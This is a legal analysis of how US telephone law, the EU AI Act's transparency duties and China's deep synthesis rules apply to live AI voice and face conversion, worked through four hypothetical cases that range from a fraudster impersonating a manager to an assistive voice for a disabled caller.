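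In *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), which the FCC cited, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described an artificial voice as including a sound like a human voice "that is originated by artificial intelligence". A plaintiff would argue that AI originates the sound the customer hears, and a caller would reply that the human originates the speech. The case concerned text messages, so the court did not have to choose between these readings, and its description does not give either side much support.

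The plaintiff's best evidence is probably a footnote in the FCC's August 2024 proposal. The agency's examples of technology for speaking "by artificial or prerecorded voice" include software that analyses the words of people with speech disabilities, older adults and accented speakers, then synthesises speech on their behalf. These people are speaking live, and the FCC still appears to regard the resulting voice as artificial. But this is only a footnote, and it concerns software that recognises the words and then generates new speech. A converter that changes the sound directly might be treated differently.

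Under the FCC's approach, a voice converted to imitate another person is probably artificial. The wording about a person who appears to be speaking fits it closely, and excluding it would let callers avoid the consent rule by hiring someone to talk. The case for covering software that leaves the speaker's own voice recognisable is much weaker.

### Courts can now disagree with the FCC

Until recently, the FCC's view might have settled the matter in most trial courts. The Hobbs Act gives federal appeals courts exclusive power to review FCC orders, normally on a challenge brought within 60 days. Many trial courts concluded that they therefore had to follow the FCC's interpretations in private lawsuits.

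In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that trial courts must interpret the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) for themselves, giving the FCC's view appropriate respect. The case concerned junk faxes, which the Act also restricts. The FCC had decided that the Act did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial court believed it had to apply that decision.

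FCC 24-17 is therefore influential but no longer binding in a lawsuit. In a dispute over live conversion, a company can argue that a live speaker's voice is not artificial whatever the FCC thinks, and a customer can argue that it is artificial without having to explain away the sentence about nobody speaking. Courts may well disagree with each other, as they already have over whether a text message counts as a call under the Act's do-not-call provisions. The FCC has treated texts as calls since 2003, but that did not prevent the split. The question of live voice conversion does not appear to have reached an appeals court.

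### Case D and the proposed exemption for disabled callers

The disabled speaker in case D has the most to lose from a broad reading. If the speaker types and a program says the words, the FCC's stated reason for calling a voice artificial applies in full, because no person is speaking. If the speaker talks and software makes the speech clearer, the result depends on the arguments above. Modelling the voice on the caller's own doesn't help much, since the ruling has no exception for callers who clone their voices.

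Few people would sue. Friends have usually given the speaker their numbers, which probably counts as consent, and the exemption for non-commercial calls covers three calls to a home landline in 30 days. A fourth call could technically be unlawful, as could a call to the mobile of a neighbour who never gave permission. The risk is greater for an employer whose disabled staff make many calls.

Voiceitt, a company that makes software for people with speech disabilities, raised the problem with the FCC in March 2024. The FCC's August proposal would exempt calls that people with speech or hearing disabilities make using any technology designed to help them communicate by phone. Callers would not have to prove they are disabled, because the FCC thought requiring proof would burden them and invade their privacy. The FCC asked for comments on whether scammers might exploit the exemption. Exempt calls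 could not contain advertising, so a disabled person who sells by phone would still need customers' consent.

The Act allows the FCC to exempt calls to mobiles only if they are free to the recipient, and the agency has held that a call that uses up a customer's allotted minutes is not free. The FCC acknowledged that disabled callers cannot be expected to check the other person's phone plan. Saunders, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of National Consumer Law Center on behalf of its low-income clients*, written with the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that this condition rules out an exemption for mobile calls. They wanted the FCC to exclude assistive devices from the definition of "artificial voice". They compared a digital device that voices a person's words to a physical prosthesis, and argued that using one should not trigger the consent rule.

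This would avoid the problem of phone charges, but *McLaughlin* has since made it riskier. Congress expressly gave the FCC power to make exemptions, and courts have good reason to respect that power if the agency keeps within its conditions. A definition of "artificial voice", by contrast, interprets the Act, and a trial court could now decline to follow it. A court could also adopt the prosthesis argument without waiting for the FCC. Someone using voice conversion to deceive could try the same argument, but Saunders and colleagues limit it to people with disabilities.

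The rest of the FCC's proposal would require callers to disclose the use of AI when they ask for consent and again at the start of each AI-generated voice call. It would define an "AI-generated call" as one that uses computational technology to "process natural language" and generate an artificial voice or text for an outgoing call. It is unclear whether this definition covers live conversion, because it depends on the voice being "artificial".

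Saunders and colleagues supported these disclosures but would apply them according to risk. A simple reminder in a generic voice would need no announcement. A call in a particular person's voice would need consent to calls from that person, so consent to messages from a ticket company would not cover a call in Taylor Swift's voice. INCOMPAS (2024), a telecoms trade association, opposed the plan, arguing in joint comments with the Cloud Communications Alliance that the FCC lacked authority to expand its use of the TCPA in this way.

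As of late 2026, the FCC appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal. According to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*, the commissioners voted unanimously in October 2025 to propose removing or simplifying several other TCPA rules, including the requirement to give a phone number in prerecorded calls.

In 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use prerecorded or AI voices in calls to mobiles without prior consent. The request included call limits and a right to opt out, and was still pending on 20 October (Dispute Index, *Political AI robocalls without consent*, 2026). The group argued that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages (Swenson, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). Consumer groups objected that it would make deceptive calls easier. If the FCC grants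 the request, political callers will not need consent even where a court regards a converted voice as artificial.

### Case B and accent conversion in call centres

*Real-time AI voice technology alters accents in Indian call centers* (Jacobs) describes how Teleperformance, the world's largest call-centre operator, uses accent conversion to soften the accents of its agents in India. The TCPA's voice rules do not apply when the customer calls the centre, however much the software changes the agent's voice. When the centre calls the customer's mobile or home phone, the company has to consider whether the agent's voice counts as artificial.

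The company's case is fairly strong. A supplier of the software told Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, that it enhances the agent's natural speech without transcribing it. That distinguishes it from the software in the FCC's footnote. But many voice converters generate all the sound the customer hears, and the FCC's example mentions accented speakers. A cautious company would get consent that mentions artificial voices.

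The possible damages explain the caution. Suppose 100 agents each place 60 sales calls a day for 20 working days, and people answer 20% of those 120,000 calls, or 24,000. Only answered calls count, at least under *Ybarra v. Dish Network* (2015), in which the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the artificial or prerecorded voice must actually speak during the call. Half of the people who answer signed a consent form that covers artificial voices, and the rest agreed only to calls from the company's agents.

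12,000 calls × $500 = $6 million

12,000 calls × $1,500 = $18 million

This is what the company could owe for one month of calls if a court finds the voices artificial. The $18 million would require proof that the company acted wilfully or knowingly, which would be hard to show while the law is unsettled. The lower sum requires no such proof. Customers could also sue together because the software treats every call the same way, though the company would argue that consent varied between customers.

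Courts might not award full statutory damages when a case involves many calls. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that a marketing company had made 1,850,440 unlawful prerecorded calls. Damages at $500 per call came to about $925 million. The Ninth Circuit set the award aside in 2022 and told the trial judge to consider whether it was unconstitutionally large.

Even if a court finds that the agent's voice is artificial, current FCC rules require the company to identify itself by name and number but not to disclose that it uses accent conversion. The August 2024 proposal would require that disclosure if its definition of an AI-generated call covers the software.

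A newer FCC proposal, *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), adopted in March, covers some of the facts that accent conversion can obscure. According to an FCC summary (2026), it would require communications companies' call centres to disclose their location during the conversation and to use workers proficient in American Standard English. Steptoe's *Press 1 for America* adds that the agency is considering whether to apply some of the rules to businesses covered by the TCPA.

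If call centres had to disclose their location, customers would know they were speaking to someone abroad even when the accent no longer suggested it. The duty would apply equally to call centres without the software, and customers still would not learn that a computer had altered the voice. The language requirement is more awkward, because if software makes an agent easier to understand, regulators will have to decide whether to assess the agent's own speech or what the customer hears.

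### Case A and calls over the internet

Case A mostly falls outside the TCPA, whatever "artificial" means. The restrictions apply to telephone calls to particular kinds of line and number, but the fraudster reaches the employee through a video meeting. Zoom and Teams normally connect two accounts without dialling a phone number. If the meeting service rings the employee's mobile to connect the audio, a lawyer could argue that the Act covers that part of the call. It is less clear whether the Act covers calls on apps such as WhatsApp, which identify users by mobile number but carry the call over the internet.

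A fraudster might ring an employee's mobile using a voice converted to sound like the manager's. If a voice converted in this way counts as artificial, the call is unlawful because the employee never consented to it. Damages for actual loss can exceed $500, so the company's lawyers could try to claim the stolen money. They would have to find the fraudster, establish that the company was entitled to sue, and show that the loss resulted from the unlawful use of the voice. If the fraudster rings the employee's office landline instead, the voice restriction probably does not apply.

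A consent rule also does little to stop someone already committing fraud, but it lets authorities prove a violation without proving that the victim lost anything. The FCC made this point in its press release, explaining that state attorneys general could already pursue the scam behind a call and that the ruling made the use of an AI voice itself unlawful.

### Caller ID and the fake Biden calls

Caller-ID authentication checks the number a call appears to come from, so it does not fill this gap. Under the STIR/SHAKEN system, the phone company where the call begins attaches a digital signature that the recipient's company can verify. The signature carries one of three ratings. An A means the company knows its customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and a C means it can confirm only where the call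 entered its network. Some older parts of the phone network cannot carry the signature.

These ratings don't cover the caller's voice. A fraudster who calls from a number registered in his own name can receive an A while speaking in the manager's voice. Authentication makes it harder for him to display the manager's number too, but people often accept an unfamiliar number if the voice is right and the caller has an excuse, such as a lost phone.

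The best-known American case on cloned voices also depended on the phone number displayed. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their votes for the general election in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the message, and the calls displayed a number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

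This was a recording with no live speaker, so the main puzzle of voice conversion did not arise. Voters could save the message and give it to investigators, and the phone companies had records of thousands of similar calls to trace. A fraudster who makes one live call leaves much less evidence.

The FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer in May 2024 and imposed it that September. The fine was for faking the caller ID with intent to cause harm, which a separate part of the law forbids, so it did not depend on the AI voice. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million to settle the FCC's case against it. The company had given the calls an A rating even though the displayed number was false.

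New Hampshire prosecutors relied on the content of the message. They charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but said he had meant them as a warning about AI. His lawyer argued that the primary had been a straw poll because the national party had not approved it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all counts.

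## The EU AI Act's marking and labelling duties during a live call

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains transparency rules that depend on whether people can find out that AI made or altered what they see and hear. US telephone law depends on whether the person called agreed to hear an artificial voice. The EU rules cover internet calls as well as phone calls, and they apply without proof that anyone lied or suffered a loss.

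The fullest official explanation is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but national regulators will probably start from them.

Article 50 divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for purely personal, non-professional activity. In case A, the provider is whoever released the conversion software and the deployer is the fraudster. In case B, the software supplier is the provider and the call-centre company is the deployer. The agent is neither, because the Commission does not treat employees who follow their employer's instructions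 as separate deployers. A call service that only transmits the altered picture is not a deployer either.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 50(1) | Provider of a system that interacts directly with people | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI |
| Article 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates or alters content | Mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable |
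| Article 50(4) | Deployer who makes a deep fake | Disclose that AI made or altered it |
| Article 50(5) | All of them | Give the information clearly, at the latest when someone first meets the system or its output |

Article 50(3) concerns software that reads emotions or sorts people by their physical features, so it does not apply to live conversion.

A deployer outside the EU has to comply if it foresees that people in the EU will see or hear the output, as a fraudster who calls an employee in Munich does. A provider outside the EU has to comply if people use its system's output in the EU, though incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use there is not enough by itself.

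### A human speaking through a filter

Article 50(1) mainly concerns chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents, and it appears not to cover live face or voice conversion. If it did, it might be the most useful rule for calls, because the notice has to reach the other person by the start of the conversation.

The European Commission explains in point 30 of the guidelines that a system interacts with people if it can take part in a two-way exchange and respond to what they say or do. A voice converter does not respond to the person at the other end of the call, because the operator does that.

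The interaction must also be direct. The Commission excludes mediated interaction, in which someone receives AI output without dealing with the system itself. One of its examples, a customer service representative who uses AI tools to help communicate with people, seems very similar to case B.

It is arguable whether this example extends to a converter. *Show your work* (2026), an analysis of the guidelines by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the representative as "separately" using an assistance tool. A program that suggests answers on the agent's second screen is separate from the conversation, whereas every sound the customer hears has passed through the converter. The Commission also warns that providers cannot avoid the rule merely because a human could step in or review the system's output.

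The counterargument seems stronger, because in live conversion the human conducts the whole conversation. The required notice would also be wrong, since Article 50(1) obliges providers to tell people that the other party is not human, and in case A the other party is human. Such a warning would still help the employee, even though it would describe a different kind of deception.

Article 50(1) can apply when software decides what to say as well as converting the voice. If a criminal group has an AI agent open each call in a cloned voice, and a human takes over in the same voice once the target is interested, Article 50(1) covers the agent's part of the call. If a chatbot drafts the replies and a human reads them out, it probably does not apply, because the Commission makes an exception for AI output that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main speaker. An operator who recites each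 line without thinking might not have "properly reviewed" it. Live translation more clearly falls outside Article 50(1), since the Commission lists automated translation among the tools that do not interact directly with people.

### Marking converted faces and voices

Article 50(2) covers AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, whether or not they are used in a conversation. The European Commission includes systems that alter existing material. The provider must mark the output so that other software can recognise it, and make available a way to detect the mark.

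The duty also isn't limited to recordings. The Commission describes audio as a time-varying signal that people can hear and video as a time-based sequence of images. Both descriptions fit a live call, so the doubt about "audio recording" in the Pennsylvania and Washington offences does not arise here. If one program changes the face and another changes the voice, each provider has to mark its own output.

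Providers do not have to mark standard editing, or output that does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A supplier of live conversion would have difficulty claiming this exception, even though the software leaves the speaker's words unchanged. The Commission's examples of changes that require marking, in point 92, include face replacement, substantial facial modification and "synthesis of realistic speech in a specific person's voice". This list covers face swaps. A supplier of voice conversion could argue that "synthesis" means turning text into speech, but this defence looks weak because voice converters commonly generate new sound too.

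The examples of minor changes include noise reduction, compression, and blurring a face or background. So if a journalist's source stays anonymous on a video call by blurring her face, the software needs no marking, but if she uses an invented face instead, marking is required.

Case D should qualify for an exemption under the Commission's guidelines. They exempt assistive technology that only transforms "authentic human input" so that people with disabilities can communicate, and they give customised neural voices (synthetic voices modelled on a particular person) as an example. The exemption should apply whether the speaker talks or types, because a human supplies the words either way. It would be harder to apply to a program that composed whole replies from a keyword.

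A company that sells a general voice-cloning tool cannot exempt the whole product just because some of its customers are disabled. According to the Commission, a system that can make both minor and substantial changes is exempt from the marking duty only for the minor ones. The simplest solution is to mark all of the tool's output. This would do disabled users little harm, since a machine-readable mark can be inaudible, unless banks or phone companies later start treating marked voices as suspicious.

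Case B falls between the examples. The company can argue that accent conversion, like noise reduction, makes speech easier to follow. But the Commission counts changes to "style" as well as meaning when deciding whether an alteration is substantial. Elsewhere in the guidelines, it concludes that a radio broadcaster who adjusts the sound without altering the speakers' words "or their way of speaking" has not created a deep fake. An accent is part of someone's way of speaking, so although this example concerns labelling, not marking, it suggests that a cautious supplier should mark the output.

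### What a mark can do during a call

Marking a call is harder than marking a file. The Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content, a voluntary guide to complying with Articles 50(2) and 50(4), generally calls for providers to use at least two kinds of mark. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) lists these as digitally signed metadata, where the format can carry it, and an imperceptible watermark in the content.

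In live conversion, metadata has no obvious way to reach the other participants. The call program compresses the frames from the virtual camera before sending them. Even if the conversion software attached a signed record, the call program would have to read it and pass it on. Marking therefore depends mostly on a watermark that survives compression and that the software can add within the fraction of a second available for each frame or chunk of sound.

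Even a mark that survives won't alert anyone by itself. Article 50(5) requires that people be informed by the time of first exposure, but the European Commission interprets first exposure to a mark as the moment when someone wants to check the content and opens the detector. The employee in case A would have to become suspicious, find the right detector and run it during the live call while her supposed manager waited. Until providers agree on common methods, she might also need to know which company's software he was using. According to DLA Piper, the Code commits providers to making their watermark detection work together by 2 February 2027.

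The marks could still help if a call program or a bank's security software checked for them automatically, so that the employee did not have to. But Article 50 does not require such a check, and finding no mark would prove little, because a fraudster can choose software whose provider ignores the rule. DLA Piper likewise notes of content in general that a missing mark does not prove that a human made it.

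### The exemption for content consumed in real time

Providers may not have to mark some real-time content at all. In point 88 of the guidelines, the European Commission says that it "may also be exempted", giving video games and virtual reality as examples. The provider has to meet all of these conditions:

- The system generates the content in real time, and people consume it immediately.
- Nobody records it, stores it or passes it on.
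- Marking is not technically feasible.
- The people exposed to it know that it is AI-generated, for example from a notice shown during the session.

Feasibility is an objective test, so a provider cannot cite a small budget as a reason not to mark. However, it does not have to use a technique that is unavailable or won't work within the system's design. Providers also have to keep up with the state of the art, so a provider that cannot feasibly mark today may have to start later.

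Marking is not necessarily infeasible just because a call is live. In December 2025, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues proposed in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that providers use marking that takes little enough computation to run in real time. They evidently expected some providers to manage this, although they were not writing specifically about calls.

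The condition on recording is harder to apply because Article 50(2) binds the provider, who must comply by the time the software goes on the market, while recording depends on what happens in each call. Anyone in a meeting may be able to press record or film the screen with a phone, and a provider whose software feeds a virtual camera cannot control this. The Commission relaxes the marking duty for AI built into closed products, such as car navigation, but expects technical measures that keep the output inside the product. Point 88 contains no such requirement, but a provider who does nothing to prevent recording would find it hard to show that nobody records.

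| Condition | Case A: false manager | Case B: accent conversion | Case C: celebrity stream | Case D: assistive voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody stores it or passes it on | Met | Met only if the centre does not record calls | Not met, because the platform keeps a replay | Usually met |
| Marking is infeasible | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| People know about the AI | Not met | Not met | Not met for every viewer | Depends on the call |
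| Does point 88 remove the duty to mark? | No | Not as described | No | Not needed, because the assistive exemption applies |

Nobody records the call in case A, which leaves investigators with little evidence but also satisfies the exemption's condition on storage. The exemption fails only because the fraudster keeps the software secret. That is a sensible result, because a mark would be most useful in such calls. But the provider has to decide whether to build in marking long before the call, without knowing whether a particular user will be honest. The only safe course for a maker of general-purpose conversion software is therefore to mark all output.

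If accent conversion needs marking at all, Case B could qualify with some changes. The company would have to tell customers about the software at the start, stop recording the calls, and show that no workable mark exists for phone audio. Many companies would rather keep the recordings, which they use for training and in disputes.

The exemption suits services that control the whole session. An online game that lets players change their voices, or a virtual meeting room where everyone appears as a lifelike avatar, could show each participant a notice on joining and switch off recording. If marking were infeasible, such services could meet every condition.

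### Labels that people on the call can notice

Article 50(4) separately requires the deployer to disclose that AI made or altered a deep fake. The European Commission requires a label that people can see or hear without special tools, so the deployer cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark.

A deep fake must resemble "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include someone who could plausibly exist. A fraudster who invents a face for a supposed company lawyer therefore makes a deep fake, as does one who copies the manager's face. The deployer does not have to intend to deceive anyone, and content can qualify if it would mislead only a foreseeable part of the audience, such as children or older people.

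The duty to disclose deep fakes can also apply when the audience is private. One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. The neighbouring duty to disclose AI-written text covers only text "published" to inform the public, but the deep fake duty does not include that word. It therefore appears to cover a call to one employee, although Denmark's proposed section 73a would not.

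In the example of the chief executive, the company would normally have its boss's permission, but the Commission still calls the avatar a deep fake. A person's consent to the use of their own likeness apparently does not prevent that classification, which is a problem for case D if the disabled speaker makes calls for an employer. The exemption for assistive voices applies to the marking duty. For the labelling duty in Article 50(4), the Commission only lists "improving accessibility" among the changes that may be too minor to create a deep fake.

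The better view is that the voice in case D is authentic in the relevant sense, because it conveys what the speaker is saying at that moment. An employer who wanted certainty might still add a spoken notice to every call, but the speaker could reasonably resent having to start each conversation by explaining the voice.

The company in case B has a good argument that the agent's voice isn't a deep fake. The customer is talking to the person they think they are talking to, about a real product. The phrase about a "way of speaking" counts against the company too, but a deep fake must also create a false appearance, and a softened accent misleads the customer about little except perhaps where the agent grew up. The argument would be much weaker if the software gave every agent the same new voice.

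In case C the streamer needs a label, unless the stream is an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, which can instead carry a disclosure that does not spoil it. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly and excludes content whose nature is unclear to the audience. Some of the streamer's viewers believe that they are watching the celebrity, so the full duty probably applies. The label also has to reach people who join late. If a deployer can foresee that some of the audience will miss the beginning, the Commission says that a notice at the start is not enough and should be followed by others where possible.

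Labelling a deep fake does not make it lawful, so a streamer who fully discloses a celebrity face swap could still infringe the celebrity's rights. The labelling duty does not apply where the law authorises the use to detect or investigate crime. An undercover officer could use live conversion without a label on that basis.

### Personal use and the professional fraudster

The labelling duty applies only to deployers, which excludes people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The European Commission treats an activity as professional if someone regularly gains an economic benefit from it, or if it forms part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. The streamer in case C earns money from the broadcast and is probably covered, but a fan who wears the same face for an unpaid stream is not. The Commission does not say how regular the benefit has to be, so it is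 unclear whether the duty covers a hobbyist who receives occasional tips from viewers.

The final guidelines appear more lenient towards private individuals than the Commission's May consultation draft. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, wrote that the draft left open a possible duty to disclose deep fakes shared publicly on matters of public interest, even by people acting privately. The final text lists deep fakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media as an example of excluded use, with no exception for matters of public interest.

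So a private citizen who streams as a well-known politician for fun, and earns nothing from it, has no duty under the AI Act to label the face swap, however many people watch. This matters most just before an election, when viewers might act on a convincing fake within hours. Other laws still apply, including the French offence of sharing a generated likeness without consent. The software's provider must still mark the output, because the exclusion covers only the user's duties.

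The fraudster in case A is a deployer if he regularly defrauds companies, because the regular economic benefit makes his activity professional under the Commission's test. The manager's face on the call is a deep fake, so Article 50 requires the fraudster to tell the employee, clearly and no later than when she first sees it, that AI has altered the picture. In a larger operation, the duty falls on whoever runs it, because the Commission treats use by people working under a professional deployer's authority as use by that deployer.

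Oddly, the duty to label is clearer for a habitual fraudster than for someone who tries the fraud once, perhaps against a former employer. The one-time fraudster could argue that the duty doesn't apply because a single theft is not a regular source of income. A regulator would probably reply that defrauding a company isn't a "purely personal" activity either.

Fraudsters will not comply, and the fraud is already a serious crime, so in case A the labelling duty adds little except another ground for a fine. It could help where fraud is hard to prove, because a regulator needs to show only that a deployer used an unlabelled deep fake, not an intent to steal or a loss. The FCC made a similar argument for treating AI voices as artificial. But someone still has to identify the caller and prove, usually without a recording, that the call used a deep fake.

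The labelling duty works better on people who can be identified and have a reputation to protect. A paid streamer, or a company that uses a presenter's cloned face for live sales calls, can easily add a label and has good reason to. But if honest users label reliably, people may come to assume that an unlabelled face is real, which would help fraudsters.

### The Code of Practice on live video and audio

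Article 50 does not specify what a label on a live call should look like. The Code of Practice adds some detail, and its approach changed between December 2025 and June 2026.

For real-time video, Bontcheva and colleagues proposed that the deployer both show an icon throughout the exposure, where feasible and without being intrusive, and open with a disclaimer that stays up long enough for people to take it in. Audio clips shorter than 30 seconds would begin with a short spoken disclaimer, and longer formats such as podcasts would repeat it in the middle and at the end. If the listener had a screen, the icon would appear there too.

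The final Code, published on 10 June 2026, appears to require less. According to DLA Piper, long-form or live video should repeat the label at intervals so that people who join late or see only a fragment still see it. Audio-only content needs a spoken disclaimer at the start.

| Format | First draft, December 2025 | Final Code, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live video | Icon throughout where feasible, plus an opening disclaimer | Label repeated at intervals |
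| Audio only | Opening disclaimer, repeated in longer formats | Spoken disclaimer at the outset |

The first draft's rule was better suited to video meetings, because a colleague who joins ten minutes late, or anyone who later sees a screenshot, will see an icon that stays on screen but may miss a label that comes and goes. This matters less in a call between two people, who are both present from the start, though one of them may still look away while the label is showing.

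Face-swap software could easily provide a permanent icon by drawing two letters in a corner of each frame before the picture reaches the virtual camera. The icon would then appear in any call program without that program's support. Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which reproduces the Commission's advice on its free "AI" icon, recommends embedding the icon in the content unless there is an equivalent, such as an overlay in the interface. The advice gives a politician's face swapped into an authentic photograph as an example of "partially AI-modified" content, and a live face swap seems to belong in that category. In user tests, people understood the icon better when a word such as "modified" accompanied it.

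The audio rule fits phone calls less well, because both versions seem written for podcasts and advertisements, where a producer prepares the disclaimer with the rest of the programme. On a call, either the software has to play the notice or the speaker has to say it, and in the second case disclosure depends entirely on the speaker's honesty. An opening notice also doesn't cover a second agent who takes over partway through the call. If that agent's voice is a deep fake, the customer presumably needs a new notice, since the European Commission applies the duty to each output.

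Bontcheva and colleagues also wanted providers to include a visible label in their software, switched on by default. This default could be valuable in live conversion, where users may not think about disclosure until the call has begun. Fraudsters would turn the label off, but many honest users would leave it on. The final guidelines treat visible labels from providers as optional.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, says that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way and can expect more questions from regulators.

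The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai. Teleperformance, whose agents in India use accent conversion, is not listed in either section. It may have concluded that its software does not need marks or labels, or chosen another way to comply.

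The list shows the limits of a voluntary code for live conversion. A company that sells to other businesses and wants a predictable relationship with regulators has a reason to sign, but the anonymous developer of a free face-swap program does not. Even so, the Act's exemption for open-source software does not remove the duties in Article 50.

### Deadlines, fines and enforcement

The labelling duty has applied to every deployer since 2 August 2026. The marking duty began the same day for new systems, but a late amendment gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December. That extension has ended, so the marking duty now covers conversion programs regardless of release date. Deployers do not have to label deep fakes they made before August, but this hardly affects live calls, which produce new content each time.

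A provider or deployer who breaks Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million. For companies the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, which it is once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two figures applies. A call-centre company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore pay up to €30 million. If a regulator treats the streamer in case C as a small enterprise with €40,000 in annual revenue, the calculation is very different:

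€40,000 × 3% = €1,200

That is the maximum, and regulators must consider factors such as intent, gravity and cooperation before setting the actual figure. A successful streamer may earn more than €1,200 in a good evening by using a celebrity's face without a label. The celebrity's claim for compensation would probably deter them more.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company makes both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it. Most face-swap and voice-conversion programs are specialised tools, so national authorities will normally handle them. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions and can fine them up to €750,000.

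Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, and authorities can also act on their own initiative. The employer in case A could therefore report the missing label. The authority would then have to identify the caller, which is a job for criminal investigators and one product regulators have little experience of. A complaint about the software is more promising, because a provider that sells openly has a website, customers and a product that the authority can test. The authority could convert a face with the program and check whether the output carries a mark, without any evidence from the original call.

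The marking duty has applied for only a few days to older programs, which include most of the conversion software people now use. The first disputes are likely to concern questions that the guidelines leave to individual cases, such as whether an alteration is substantial. Garina expects these questions to remain uncertain until regulators have built up a body of decisions.

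## China, South Korea and India: duties on the service that does the conversion

Chinese law places most of its duties on the company whose service converts the face or voice, whereas the EU's labelling duty falls on the fraudster in case A, who will ignore it. The company is easier to find than the caller, and it can act before the call starts because the user first has to give it a photograph or voice sample to imitate.

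### China's deep synthesis provisions

The main text is the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using AI to generate or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Article 23's examples include voice conversion, the editing of voice attributes, face swapping and face manipulation. The definition does not require a recording or a file, so it covers live conversion as well as edited clips.

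Article 9 requires the provider of such a service to verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service. The provider may not offer "information publication services" to anyone it has not verified. That phrase describes an app with its own video feed better than a program that only supplies a virtual camera, but the duty to verify applies to both.

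Under Article 14, a provider that offers face or voice editing must prompt users to notify the people whose personal information they are editing and to get their separate consent, meaning consent to this particular use. In a face swap, the better reading is that these people include the person in the photograph. Read literally, the rule might cover only the performer, which would make it almost pointless because the performer chose to use the software. The main weakness is that the provider only has to prompt users. It doesn't have to see any consent, and a box for the user to tick might be enough.

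Article 10 goes further. Providers must review users' inputs and the results, keep logs, and act on illegal content by warning users, restricting them or closing their accounts. Reviewing a live performance is hard, but a service could fairly easily review the photograph beforehand by comparing it with a database of well-known faces and refusing a match. This would probably stop the streamer in case C but not the fraudster in case A, because a company's finance manager is unlikely to be in the database.

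Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on output that might confuse or mislead the public, and lists face swapping, voice imitation and any editing that significantly changes someone's identifying characteristics. The duty depends on the kind of service, so a provider could not easily avoid it by arguing that a particular call reached only one person. Whether the article covers accent conversion, as in case B, is arguable because the agent may still be recognisable. Article 16 also requires a technical mark that does not interfere with use, and Article 18 forbids anyone to remove or hide the label or the mark.

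App stores must check that a service has completed the required security assessment and registration with regulators, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. This control is useful on phones, but it does not cover face-swap programs downloaded from a website to a desktop computer.

The provisions set no fines of their own. They refer to penalties in other laws, with heavier penalties for violations that have serious consequences. Regulators can also make a provider suspend the registration of new users.

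### Which labels need a file

China's central government added detail in its *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). Neither text mentions live streaming or calls, and several of their requirements presuppose that the content is a file.

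| Requirement | Needs a file? | Effect on a live call or stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark in the file's metadata | Yes | None until someone saves a replay |
| Visible or audible label in downloaded or exported content | Yes | Covers the replay only |
| Platform check of the metadata | Yes | The platform has to rely on the user's declaration or its own detection |
| Text in the opening frame of a video | No, but it assumes a beginning | People who join later miss it |
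| Spoken notice or rhythm in audio | No | Possible, but intrusive in conversation |
| Continuous text in an interactive interface | No | Works if the service controls the screen |
| Watermark in the picture or sound | No | Optional |

The compulsory embedded mark is metadata, which the measures define as descriptive information in a file's header. The standard prescribes the fields, including the provider's name and a unique number for the content. As in the EU, such a mark has no obvious way to pass through a virtual camera. The EU addresses this with a watermark, but the Chinese measures only encourage watermarks and the standard expressly leaves them optional. China's embedded marking therefore misses live conversion almost entirely.

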